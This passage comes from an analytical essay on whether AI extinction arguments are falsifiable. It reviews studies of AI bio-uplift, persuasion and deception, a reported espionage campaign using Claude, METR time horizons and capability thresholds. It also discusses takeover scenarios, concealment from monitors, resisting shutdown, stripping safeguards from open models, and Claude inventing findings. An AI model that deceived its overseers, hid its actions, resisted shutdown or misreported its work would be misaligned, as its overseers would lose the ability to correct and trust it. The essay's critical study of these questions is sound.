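The tasks were also easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the steps into one project. But the participants were novices, and Aum had trained scientists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from AI because they can tell when its answers are wrong. A trial with experts might therefore find a larger effect, or a smaller one if experts had less to learn.

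Before the trial, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Both predictions were too high. Forecasters often underestimate AI's effects, so this result is a useful corrective. But the trial ended in August 2025 and tested older models, so it isn't a reason to feel reassured about the models of December 2026.

Developers have to judge new models in less time than a trial of this length takes. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement, but doubted that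 the tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

These thresholds roughly match the difference between catastrophe and extinction. A known weapon could kill a great many people if it were more widely available. No known pathogen would kill everyone, so an AI that meant to cause extinction by disease would need a new one. On Anthropic's assessment, then, its models had reached the level that matters for catastrophe by autumn 2026, but not the level that extinction would require.

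### Changing minds, with and without permission

AI has done much better at persuasion than at laboratory work, at least with people who have agreed to talk to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three online experiments with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

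In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared frontier models with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 text conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. AI moved people's views on policy about 5 points further than the human experts did, and raised nearly three times as much money for charity. The rules probably helped the AI somewhat, since the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply, and an AI can produce a paragraph of facts in seconds. But an AI adviser would have the same advantage in real life.

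Attitudes are easy to change in a survey, so the donations are important evidence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also measured behaviour, by asking people after a conversation whether they wanted to sign a petition, and found sizeable effects.

None of this is quite what the scenarios need. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The AI in *AI 2027* has to manipulate people, because no official would knowingly help it replace humanity.

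The closest test of deception is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had promoted the conspiracy. However, a later correction reversed the effect, and telling the model to be accurate made it far less effective at promoting the theory. The correction matters most for takeover scenarios, because a deception has to hold up when people who know better dispute it, unless the AI can keep those people quiet.

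Secret persuasion also looks weak when people use AI as they normally would. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, it secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Part of this roughly tenfold difference in standard deviations may be because the open conversation came at the end.

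Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power measured in experiments has not appeared in the world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to these models and a motive to use them, yet he finds no evidence that the models have had much effect. This is decent evidence about elections but weaker evidence about secret influence, since the best manipulation would leave little trace.

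Mass persuasion is not the most important part of these scenarios. Most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so Kalla's chatbot had few chances to persuade them. The officials in *AI 2027*, however, spend hours a day asking their AI about the decisions it is trying to influence. They also have colleagues, rivals and other sources of advice, which the experiments' participants, alone at a keyboard, did not. Nobody has tested whether an AI could capture a government department, and the experiments so far make this more believable but don't come close to establishing it.

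### Breaking into systems and running a shop

The best-known evidence on infrastructure is Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign, which TakeoverBench also cites. Anthropic said a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work.

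This is more than uplift in the ordinary sense, because the AI did most of the work. It is still a case of people using AI, since they chose the targets and deceived Claude into helping. (TakeoverBench cites the report in support of a story about AI manipulating people, but here people manipulated the AI.) Espionage is also easier than what the scenarios require, because a spy only needs to get in once and copy something, whereas an AI with lasting control of a power grid would have to keep the engineers from taking it back.

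Official tests suggest that AI models are rapidly improving at cybersecurity. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth of the time in early 2024. That assessment is a year old, and the models have improved since. However, it measured skill at set tasks, without the kind of defence an electricity company would mount after a first attack on its network.

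There is less evidence on economic control. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. In a later phase, newer models mostly stopped losing money, but customers could still talk them into foolish deals.

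The shop experiment was harder than running an ordinary shop because the customers were amused AI researchers, who tried harder to fool the shopkeeper than most customers would. It was also easier, because the landlord wanted the experiment to continue. Karnofsky's scenario needs AIs that can earn enough to rent computers and buy property while hiding what the money is for. The donations in the persuasion experiment suggest that AI can be good at getting people to hand over money. But running a business also requires noticing mistakes and recovering from them over months, an ability that matters in every scenario.

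### How long an AI can work alone

METR's usual measure of that ability is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert would take over each task, then fits a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success. In simplified form:

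chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, reaching about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in about September 2028. Critics have asked for dated predictions like this, although this one is about an ability and not about whether anyone will die.

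Succeeding half the time is not good enough for a secret plan. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 1. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then succeed 90% of the time at three-hour tasks and 99% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes. If people would shut an AI down after discovering one mistake, the AI needs a far longer horizon than its plan seems to require, or the ability to notice and fix its mistakes before anybody sees them.

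The tasks are also skewed towards work that a computer can mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, after rating models clearly below it a year earlier.

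Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares trends based on METR's work with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He says the trend implied that, on 1 September 2026, AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That task length is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes.

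Naam discusses several possible innocent explanations for part of this gap. Some of the tasks staff set may be impossible, for example, and Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies. But a takeover would be much more like messy office work than a benchmark. Nobody would give the AI clear instructions, and it couldn't run a program to check whether a minister still trusted it. If Naam is even roughly right, the step in these scenarios that needs years of unsupervised planning is further away than the time horizons suggest.

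### Against the makers' wishes

In all the experiments above, the AI was following instructions. To take over, an AI would have to use the same abilities without permission, while its makers watched for signs of this.

According to Axios's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report said that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That assessment covered the systems of early 2026, and AI systems change quickly. Even so, METR's results on judgement and Naam's on real work suggest that the long-term planning such a takeover needs is still some way off.

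AI agents have started to do things outside the laboratory that their makers did not intend. On 30 September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing on "rogue AI". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and similar patterns across the industry. Incidents like this are the most relevant evidence for the motive claim, because nobody staged them. They count against the view that an AI only does what people tell it to do. But misbehaving during a task is very different from wanting to replace humanity, and an AI that people catch has not shown that it can hide what it does.

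Incident counts alone can't distinguish an AI that is good at hiding from a well-behaved one, because both would produce fewer incidents. Researchers can partly get around this by testing concealment directly, for example by telling a model to hide something and seeing whether monitors notice. Such a test measures whether the AI *could* deceive its makers if it tried. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that testing whether an AI has a dangerous ability requires a different test from testing whether it is inclined to use it.

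### Thresholds as warning signs

Developers' capability thresholds are the most practical answer so far to Andreessen's question of how anyone would know that danger was near. A company names an ability in advance, tests its models for it, and says what precautions it will take when a model has it.

A threshold, however, covers only what a company will do if the sign appears. Few proponents have committed themselves to what they would conclude if it didn't, for example if models stayed below the higher biological threshold for ten more years. Proponents who expect a superintelligence to invent its own means of catastrophe have no particular reason to do so.

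It can also be hard to tell whether AI has crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. These two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But the two organisations disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed, even though METR had unusually good access to the company's private data.

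Outsiders can't settle whether AI has these abilities. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to take the assessment's findings on trust.

Companies can also move their thresholds. OpenAI's first framework for catastrophic risks, published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside biology and hacking. In its April 2025 revision, the company dropped persuasion from that list and left it to its other policies. OpenAI might have been right to do this, since AI persuasion seems to have had little effect on elections. But a reader who had taken that threshold as the danger sign would have lost it shortly before the strongest evidence appeared that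 AI is more persuasive than human experts.

Changing a criterion can be legitimate. Hong and colleagues changed one of their definitions of success after their trial had finished, but before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have been steering the result. That is much harder to rule out when a company sets the threshold, runs the test, sees the score and has a product to release. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a change if the company announced it before testing the model it affected.

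A more mundane problem is that the tests become too easy to measure the best models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test and few long tasks remained to distinguish it from a better model. The estimates also became sensitive to the method of analysis. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

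The trend has held up better than the individual numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The estimates are therefore good enough to tell whether AI is improving quickly, but not whether a model has passed a 40-hour threshold.

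Harder tests take a lot of skilled work. Having two experts attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, and at the current rate of progress the test might be out of date within months of being finished.

The failure that would matter most is a jump in ability between tests. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she decided that her forecast had been much too conservative, although she was an experienced forecaster and the trend was fairly smooth. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a company that tests every six months should expect the horizon to triple between tests, even without surprises.

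Danger may not rise as smoothly as the horizon does. A project with ten necessary steps fails if the AI can manage only nine, so an improvement that looks small on a test might be enough to let it finish. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group got further through the steps but didn't finish more often, and a modest improvement at the right step could turn that partial progress into success. Developers can allow for this by setting the alarm well below the dangerous level and by tracking partial progress, but this leads to more false alarms, which people learn to ignore.

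### Smaller questions

Sienicki and Sienicki do not rule out estimating the chance of extinction, but they propose that researchers also measure narrower things:

- how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time
- how often they succeed in stopping it once they have detected it
- how often essential services survive or recover after a specified disruption

Detection counts as "in time" only if people can still act on it. Researchers also have to count false alarms and specify, for each measurement, the system, its permissions and how long they watched it.

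These quantities combine in a simple way:

chance of stopping an attempt = chance of timely detection × chance of success once detected

If people detected 90% of attempts in time and stopped 80% of those, they would stop 72% of all attempts. They would probably stop the first one and learn from it. But if they learned nothing and the attempts were independent, the chance of stopping five in a row would be 0.72^5, or about 19%. Two people who disagree about extinction could use this calculation to find out why. One might expect detection to get worse as AIs improve, while the other expects the first failed attempt to make people much better at stopping later ones.

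These measurements answer the unfalsifiability charge better than a list of weapons does, because each could prove someone wrong. If monitors keep catching AI deception, proponents who say it will go unnoticed are wrong, and sceptics who rely on the off switch are wrong if operators keep reaching it too late.

Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that results from current systems may not carry over to more capable ones, and that recovery from a local disruption doesn't establish the odds of recovering from a worldwide one. A city that loses power can borrow engineers and generators from a neighboring city, but not if that city has lost power too.

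## What happens to the claim when a route fails

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, replied to RAND's study a month after it came out. RAND had concluded that nuclear weapons would leave survivors, but it could not determine whether pathogens would. The Observatory didn't dispute RAND's estimates, but argued that an AI could use means other than the three RAND had studied and need not start by killing everyone. The reply is therefore a good test of whether the named means supported the extinction claim or only illustrated it.

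The Observatory's complaint about the three means is fair, since RAND's hypothesis covered any tools an AI might have. The Observatory also asked a good question about one step, which was why RAND thought an attack with pathogens would need capable robots when an AI could hire or deceive people. But it was wrong to accuse the researchers of trying to predict what a superintelligence would do. They asked whether an attack with certain weapons could succeed, and the number of nuclear warheads, about 12,000, does not depend on how intelligent the AI launching them is.

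### Rotterdam, 1940

The Observatory's main argument is that conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. When German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the nine million inhabitants of the Netherlands surrendered:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

On this view, an AI could take control by killing very few people and then cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

This order of events improves on the one in RAND's scenarios. An AI that already ruled people could keep them working in the power stations while it built robots to replace them, and it could take its time looking for isolated communities.

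The ratio of deaths to population is much weaker evidence. Applied to the whole world, it implies that about a million deaths would be enough for global conquest. COVID-19 killed at least seven times as many, but there was no enemy to surrender to. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had been winning for five days, had killed more than 2,000 of their soldiers and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Britain kept fighting even though the Blitz killed about 43,000 civilians there, roughly seven times the Dutch share of the population.

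The Observatory needs to explain what an AI would use for an army. It suggests that an AI might manipulate people through the media, or steal from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to pay people to do what it needs. Both means already exist, and researchers can test how good AI is at them, but the skill shown so far is far below what conquering the world would take.

What happened after the surrender is more informative. During five years of occupation the Germans murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, which supports the Observatory's view that control makes mass killing much easier. But about a quarter survived, many of them in hiding, although the occupiers had an army, good population records and every intention of killing them all. (An AI that ruled the whole world would have more time, since no foreign army would be coming to stop it.)

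Control need not lead to extinction, either. One commenter in another forum discussion thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely but extinction would be unlikely to follow. The Observatory adds that people with bad intentions might use AI to take control, but dictators generally want people to rule.

Proponents still talk in public about AI killing people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He puts the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. If proponents now meant only that AI could take control, they could defend that as a more modest claim.

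### "By definition"

A LessWrong commenter called JanJoar thought the Observatory was making too many unscientific assumptions. JanJoar argued that a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools, so the first step should be to describe "a counterexample strategy that an AI could use". JanJoar also complained that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. Losing control to an AI, JanJoar added, would not make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons.

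The author replied that an AI in control of a population could kill it, because whoever controls a population can "by definition" do whatever they want with it. The AI could order some people to kill others, or get a few people to make weapons for an invented reason. It would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years.

The author has the stronger argument about nuclear weapons. RAND's conclusion depended on how many warheads exist now, and an AI that ran the world's factories could build more. JanJoar asked for a strategy and got an outline of one, but it assumes the AI has already gained control, which is the hardest part.

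The words "by definition" are a mistake, however. If control means the power to do anything at all, then an AI in control could kill everyone, but only because of how we have defined "control". We would still need to know whether an AI could ever get that much power. Rotterdam is not evidence that it could, because the Germans only had control in the ordinary sense, which people can evade.

A timeframe of billions of years is worse, because nobody will ever be able to say that the prediction has failed. It also doesn't help defend Hubinger's estimate, which is about the next ten years.

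The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that number crunching would do little to prove or disprove it, which it calls an inherently frustrating property of the subject. This is very close to Andreessen's charge that the extinction argument can't be tested. The admission also works against both sides, because if calculation can't disprove the scenario, it can't support it either. Yet the Observatory calls RAND "vastly overconfident" and ends by assuring readers that real experts know AI may well cause extinction.

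Another commenter suggested asking sceptics how many people an AI could kill *at most*, and then nudging them to improve on their first plan, as one does with a chatbot. This might start a useful conversation, but people's estimates will rise if they are only ever nudged to raise them. A fairer version would also ask proponents what would make them lower their own estimates.

### A cultist asks for a virus

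Nielsen, whose history of Aum Shinrikyo came up earlier, built his 2025 talk around a scenario that he repairs as objections come in. A doomsday cultist asks a superintelligence to design a virus with the worst features of several known ones, and to help release it. He says the scenario isn't meant to convince anyone and is there to show how these arguments usually go. They go like this:

- *The AI will refuse.* Some AIs will, but armies, open-source groups and people who dislike censorship will build others that don't. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an existing open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.
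- *Such a virus may be impossible.* Nobody knows, but each feature exists separately in nature. In any case a death rate of "only" 50%, 90% or 99% would be small comfort, because war and failing infrastructure would kill many of the survivors.
- *The cultist could just search the internet.* That was a reasonable objection to early AI, but putting scattered knowledge together is much of what an outstanding scientist does.
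- *Nobody really wants to end the world.* Aum did.
- *Society will stop it in other ways.* Probably for a while, but perhaps not for long.

Nielsen then asks, more generally, whether there is any "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is the idea that one exists. Nielsen says that, fortunately, we don't know of one yet. When his imaginary sceptic objects that this isn't really a worry about AI, Nielsen agrees. He is worried about destructive ingenuity in general, and AI would supply a great deal of it.

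The answers are not equally good. The first is testable, because it implies that people will keep finding cheap ways to strip the safeguards from new open models. The second changes the outcome from a virus killing everyone to a virus killing perhaps 90%, which would be a catastrophe. War and hunger might then kill the rest, but Nielsen doesn't try to show this. He does warn at the start that he will use "existential risk" loosely enough to include disasters that people survive. The final move to recipes for ruin protects the argument even if the virus route fails, since there could always be another recipe.

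### Repairs that risk something

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) offered a way to tell good repairs from bad ones. He was a colleague of Popper's and thought Popper's rule was too strict. Scientists keep theories that the evidence seems to contradict, and they are often right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example of Copernicus. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year, but nobody could see any shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published.

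Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories instead of a single one. The theories in a series share a *hard core*, which their supporters refuse to give up. Around it is a *protective belt* of further assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. In Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, a series is progressive if it meets two conditions:

1. Each new version predicts something new, which earlier versions and rival theories would not have led anyone to expect.
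2. Some of these new predictions turn out to be true.

A research programme that fails to predict new facts is degenerating, according to Lakatos's radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973). His example of success is Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet decades ahead. Lakatos says that Halley's prediction was correct to the minute, but Halley only named the year. His example of failure, like Popper's, is Marxism, whose assumptions he says were "cooked up after the event".

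Copernicus's followers explained the missing shift by saying that the stars were too far away. This must have sounded like an excuse, but it implied that a good enough telescope would reveal the shift, and in 1838 one did. A long wait for a test is therefore no objection to a repair. But nobody has said what observation would test the Observatory's repair, even after billions of years.

In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of the extinction argument is that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, and the routes belong to the protective belt. When proponents replaced nanotechnology with existing means, they added the implication that AI becomes dangerous at a lower level of skill, which people can test for. That satisfies half of the first condition. AI has become much better at biology and hacking since then, but optimists predicted that too, so the improvement doesn't count as new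 in Lakatos's sense.

The move from killing to control could pass the test if proponents treated it as a claim about the order of events. It would predict that AIs will gain lasting power over institutions while nearly everyone is still alive, after acquiring the abilities that Axios lists as missing, such as hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. If AIs acquired all of these abilities and people stayed firmly in charge for decades, that would count against the claim. The move fails the test if proponents define control as the power to do anything. Lakatos called this kind of repair a "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation".

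He was also lenient towards young theories, which he thought might need decades before they predicted anything. Nielsen asks for similar patience, using climate science as an example. In the early twentieth century, two leading scientists, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions would warm the climate, because each trusted a different simple model. Satisfactory models began to arrive only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the simple-model stage. That justifies continuing to work on the extinction argument, but not being 90% sure of it already.

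### What a failed route should cost

A little arithmetic shows how far a proponent's confidence ought to move. Suppose a proponent thinks that if an AI tried to kill everyone, a pandemic would have a 0.3 chance of being enough. All the means nobody has named have a 0.2 chance between them. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one would be enough is:

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.56 = 0.44

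A critic then shows that any pandemic would leave survivors who could recover. The pandemic's 0.3 becomes zero, and the total falls from 0.44 to 0.2. If the proponent still says 0.44 without having learned anything new about the other means, the 0.44 never depended on the pandemic.

Someone can consistently hold the claim without relying on the pandemic route. If they give the unnamed means a 0.9 chance, they start at 0.93 and fall only to 0.9 when that route fails. Yudkowsky and Soares are roughly in this position, since they expect a superintelligence to find something better than anything we can think of. But the pandemic then adds only three percentage points, so it is a bit misleading to offer it to a sceptic as the reason to worry. The 0.9 needs its own argument, which a list of existing means can't provide.

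Most real evidence is less decisive than this. If a study only halved the estimated chance of a pandemic, to 0.15, the total would fall to 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The reason the route failed also matters. Nuclear weapons fall short because there are too few of them, which is not evidence about other means. If a pandemic failed because isolated communities survived, that would be a reason to doubt any other means that has to spread from person to person, including some nobody has named yet. If that doubt lowered the 0.2 to 0.1, the total would be 0.1.

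If the pandemic route fails, the proponent may well name another. The new route was already part of the 0.2, so naming it raises the total only if it turns out to be more plausible than expected. For example, a proponent or sceptic who had never thought of powerful greenhouse gases should have become somewhat more confident in the claim after reading RAND's study.

### Routes too dangerous to publish

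Proponents have one excuse for vagueness that astronomers never needed. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well about extinction, whether or not the danger is real:

1. The best argument would be a detailed, convincing path to extinction, but publishing one would help to create the danger.
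2. A strong enough argument would probably make people act, and so prevent what it predicted.
3. Any path that a person can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go wrong. He sympathised, but thought the vagueness was something to celebrate. He compares the situation to a boss asking you to make the case for firing you, when it is in your interest to do it badly. The lack of a detailed scenario normally counts against a risk, but Nielsen argues that it counts much less here because responsible people would keep such scenarios to themselves.

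He is right about only some kinds of detail. Danger is a good reason to leave out how to make a weapon, but it does not explain why so many proponents fail to say who would run the power stations afterwards, or why people on remote islands would die. RAND discussed both questions and reached its conclusions without telling anyone how to carry out an attack. Most of the details Ng found missing were similarly harmless.

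One LessWrong commenter argues that the danger of publishing a route is exaggerated, because the governments and companies able to build superintelligence will already know the realistic scenarios, and something like 99.9999999% of everyone else has no power to carry them out. Applied to the world's population, that figure still leaves about eight people who could. Publishing a route might also give one of the others the power they lacked.

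Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't tell whether someone is withholding a dangerous method or has none. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee he knew a way of building one that was so simple he would rather not explain it. Taylor's record made this believable. But after McPhee published the remarks, at least two people worked out plausible designs of their own, so merely hinting that a route exists can be risky.

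The second paradox bears directly on falsifiability because, if people heed the warning and nothing happens, proponents will say the warning worked and critics will say there was never any danger. Proponents can avoid some of this by predicting what would happen if nobody acted and naming something that can be measured in the meantime. Scientists who warned about the ozone layer did both. After governments restricted the chemicals responsible, researchers could see levels of those chemicals fall and the ozone slowly begin to recover, so hardly anyone now thinks the warning was a false alarm.

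The third paradox does little to weaken the existing-means reply, which does not rely on superhuman invention. But if a person can describe the route, people with a sufficiently capable AI tool might be able to follow it without a rogue AI. Nielsen accepts this and wishes that people would pay more attention to misuse. It is a bigger problem for proponents who worry mainly about misaligned AI.

### Review behind closed doors

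A partial remedy is to show the dangerous details to a few people and publish only their verdict. For example, from 1964 to 1967 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, had a few newly qualified physicists try to design an atomic bomb without access to secret information. Weapons experts judged that the design would probably have worked. The government eventually released a heavily redacted report that gave the public this verdict but not the design.

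A panel on extinction routes could work in a similar way. It would need specialists in the relevant science and some committed sceptics, because a panel of people who already agreed would persuade nobody else. Proponents would submit their best routes and say beforehand how much their confidence would fall if the panel found a fatal flaw. The panel would publish its verdicts, general reasons and any dissent. It should also report how many routes it had rejected, since one undecided route means less if forty others have failed.

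Outsiders would have to trust the members of such a panel, and every extra member would be another possible leak. Announcing that a route was sound might encourage someone to look for it, as Taylor's remark did. The experts could also judge only routes that somebody had thought of. They might raise or lower the 0.3 in the example a great deal, but they could change the 0.2 much less.

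## How much certainty the scenarios can support

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI all think extinction is close to inevitable, but they attach different conditions to the claim. MIRI's research leaders give their figure of more than 90% for a world in which governments don't intervene aggressively. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence. MIRI's figure therefore also has to allow for the chance that nobody manages to build one:

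chance of extinction without intervention = chance that somebody builds a superintelligence × chance that it then kills everyone

If the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence is 0.95, an overall extinction risk of at least 0.9 requires the chance that it then kills everyone to be at least 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.947. All the ways people might survive it can then have a combined chance of at most about 5%. It might have harmless goals, its makers might catch it in time, or it might try to kill everyone and fail.

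### Familiar means have familiar weaknesses

Relying on existing means makes a failed attempt more likely. Yudkowsky could give self-copying machines whatever properties his story needed, because nobody has built any. A pandemic has to reach isolated communities, but people can watch for outbreaks and close their borders. Factories for the most powerful greenhouse gases would be enormous and hard to hide. An AI with a great deal of money still needs people willing to work for it, and some of them might tell others. Even if these obstacles usually failed to stop an AI, they could still make a claim of 95% too high.

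However, if existing means are enough to cause a catastrophe, AIs well short of superintelligence could use them, so more AIs would be able to attempt one. Someone who hears the existing-means reply could reasonably become more worried about catastrophe and less sure of extinction.

### Practising on weaker AI

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI won't jump from harmless to unstoppable. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily switch it off, but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to spend time in this middle range, where people can find faults and correct them. They also imagine engineering people to be more intelligent over many generations, until the enhanced could easily defeat everyone else. Nobody would say that the engineers had only one chance to make this safe. As evidence that faults in AI can be corrected along the way, they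 cite language models, which became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that there is a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and "after", when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. They say that however slowly AI improves, engineers have to learn their lessons before the gap and rely on them afterwards. They compare AIs to unfriendly dragons, which will one day "look at each other and nod and then roast you" whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues answer that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

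Gradual progress doesn't close the gap, but the lessons may still hold across it. A participant in a forum argument about MIRI's essay pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Whether the lessons hold depends on what changes in between. MIRI's most worrying answer is that a weak AI has a reason to behave well that a strong one lacks. MIRI compares testing an AI to giving somebody power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. If AIs behave well only because they are weak, years of good behaviour are very little evidence of how strong ones will behave.

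Another participant in the argument supposed that two dozen things change across the gap. Careful engineers see early signs of twelve and foresee six more, which leaves six surprises. Whether these would kill everyone depends on how dangerous each one is. If each has an independent 10% chance of being fatal, people survive with probability 0.9^6, or about 53%. For extinction to be 90% likely, each would need about a 32% chance of being fatal. The argument gives us reason to worry about the gap, but anyone who claims extinction is 90% likely on this basis still has to justify a risk that high for each surprise.

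Existing means also affect where the gap lies. If an AI needs only a pandemic and some hired helpers, it crosses the gap at a lower level of ability, and engineers get less practice than if it first needs a robotic economy. On METR's measurements, AI would take a little under two years to progress from tasks that take a person about a day to tasks that take a person a year. That is enough time for several generations of models but perhaps not for much legislation, since the European Union took just over three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. One critic in the forum argument thought that three years with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely, which would reduce a 90% estimate to 30%.

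### Checkpoints

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a related argument from remarks by the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
2. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and lose the ability to shut it down.
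3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the threat.

Pinker's version is the shortest. If you are worried about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer, "don't build one".

The conclusion is about what people can do, so it isn't a forecast of what they will do. In 2016, Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off if an AI tried to exterminate them. By 2023, he was warning about existential risk himself, though mainly from malicious people.

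Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives offer little protection, because it could earn money by trading, hack into weapons systems and keep copies of itself in many places. They are more hopeful about an earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build it, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous model in time or agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no AI company joined.

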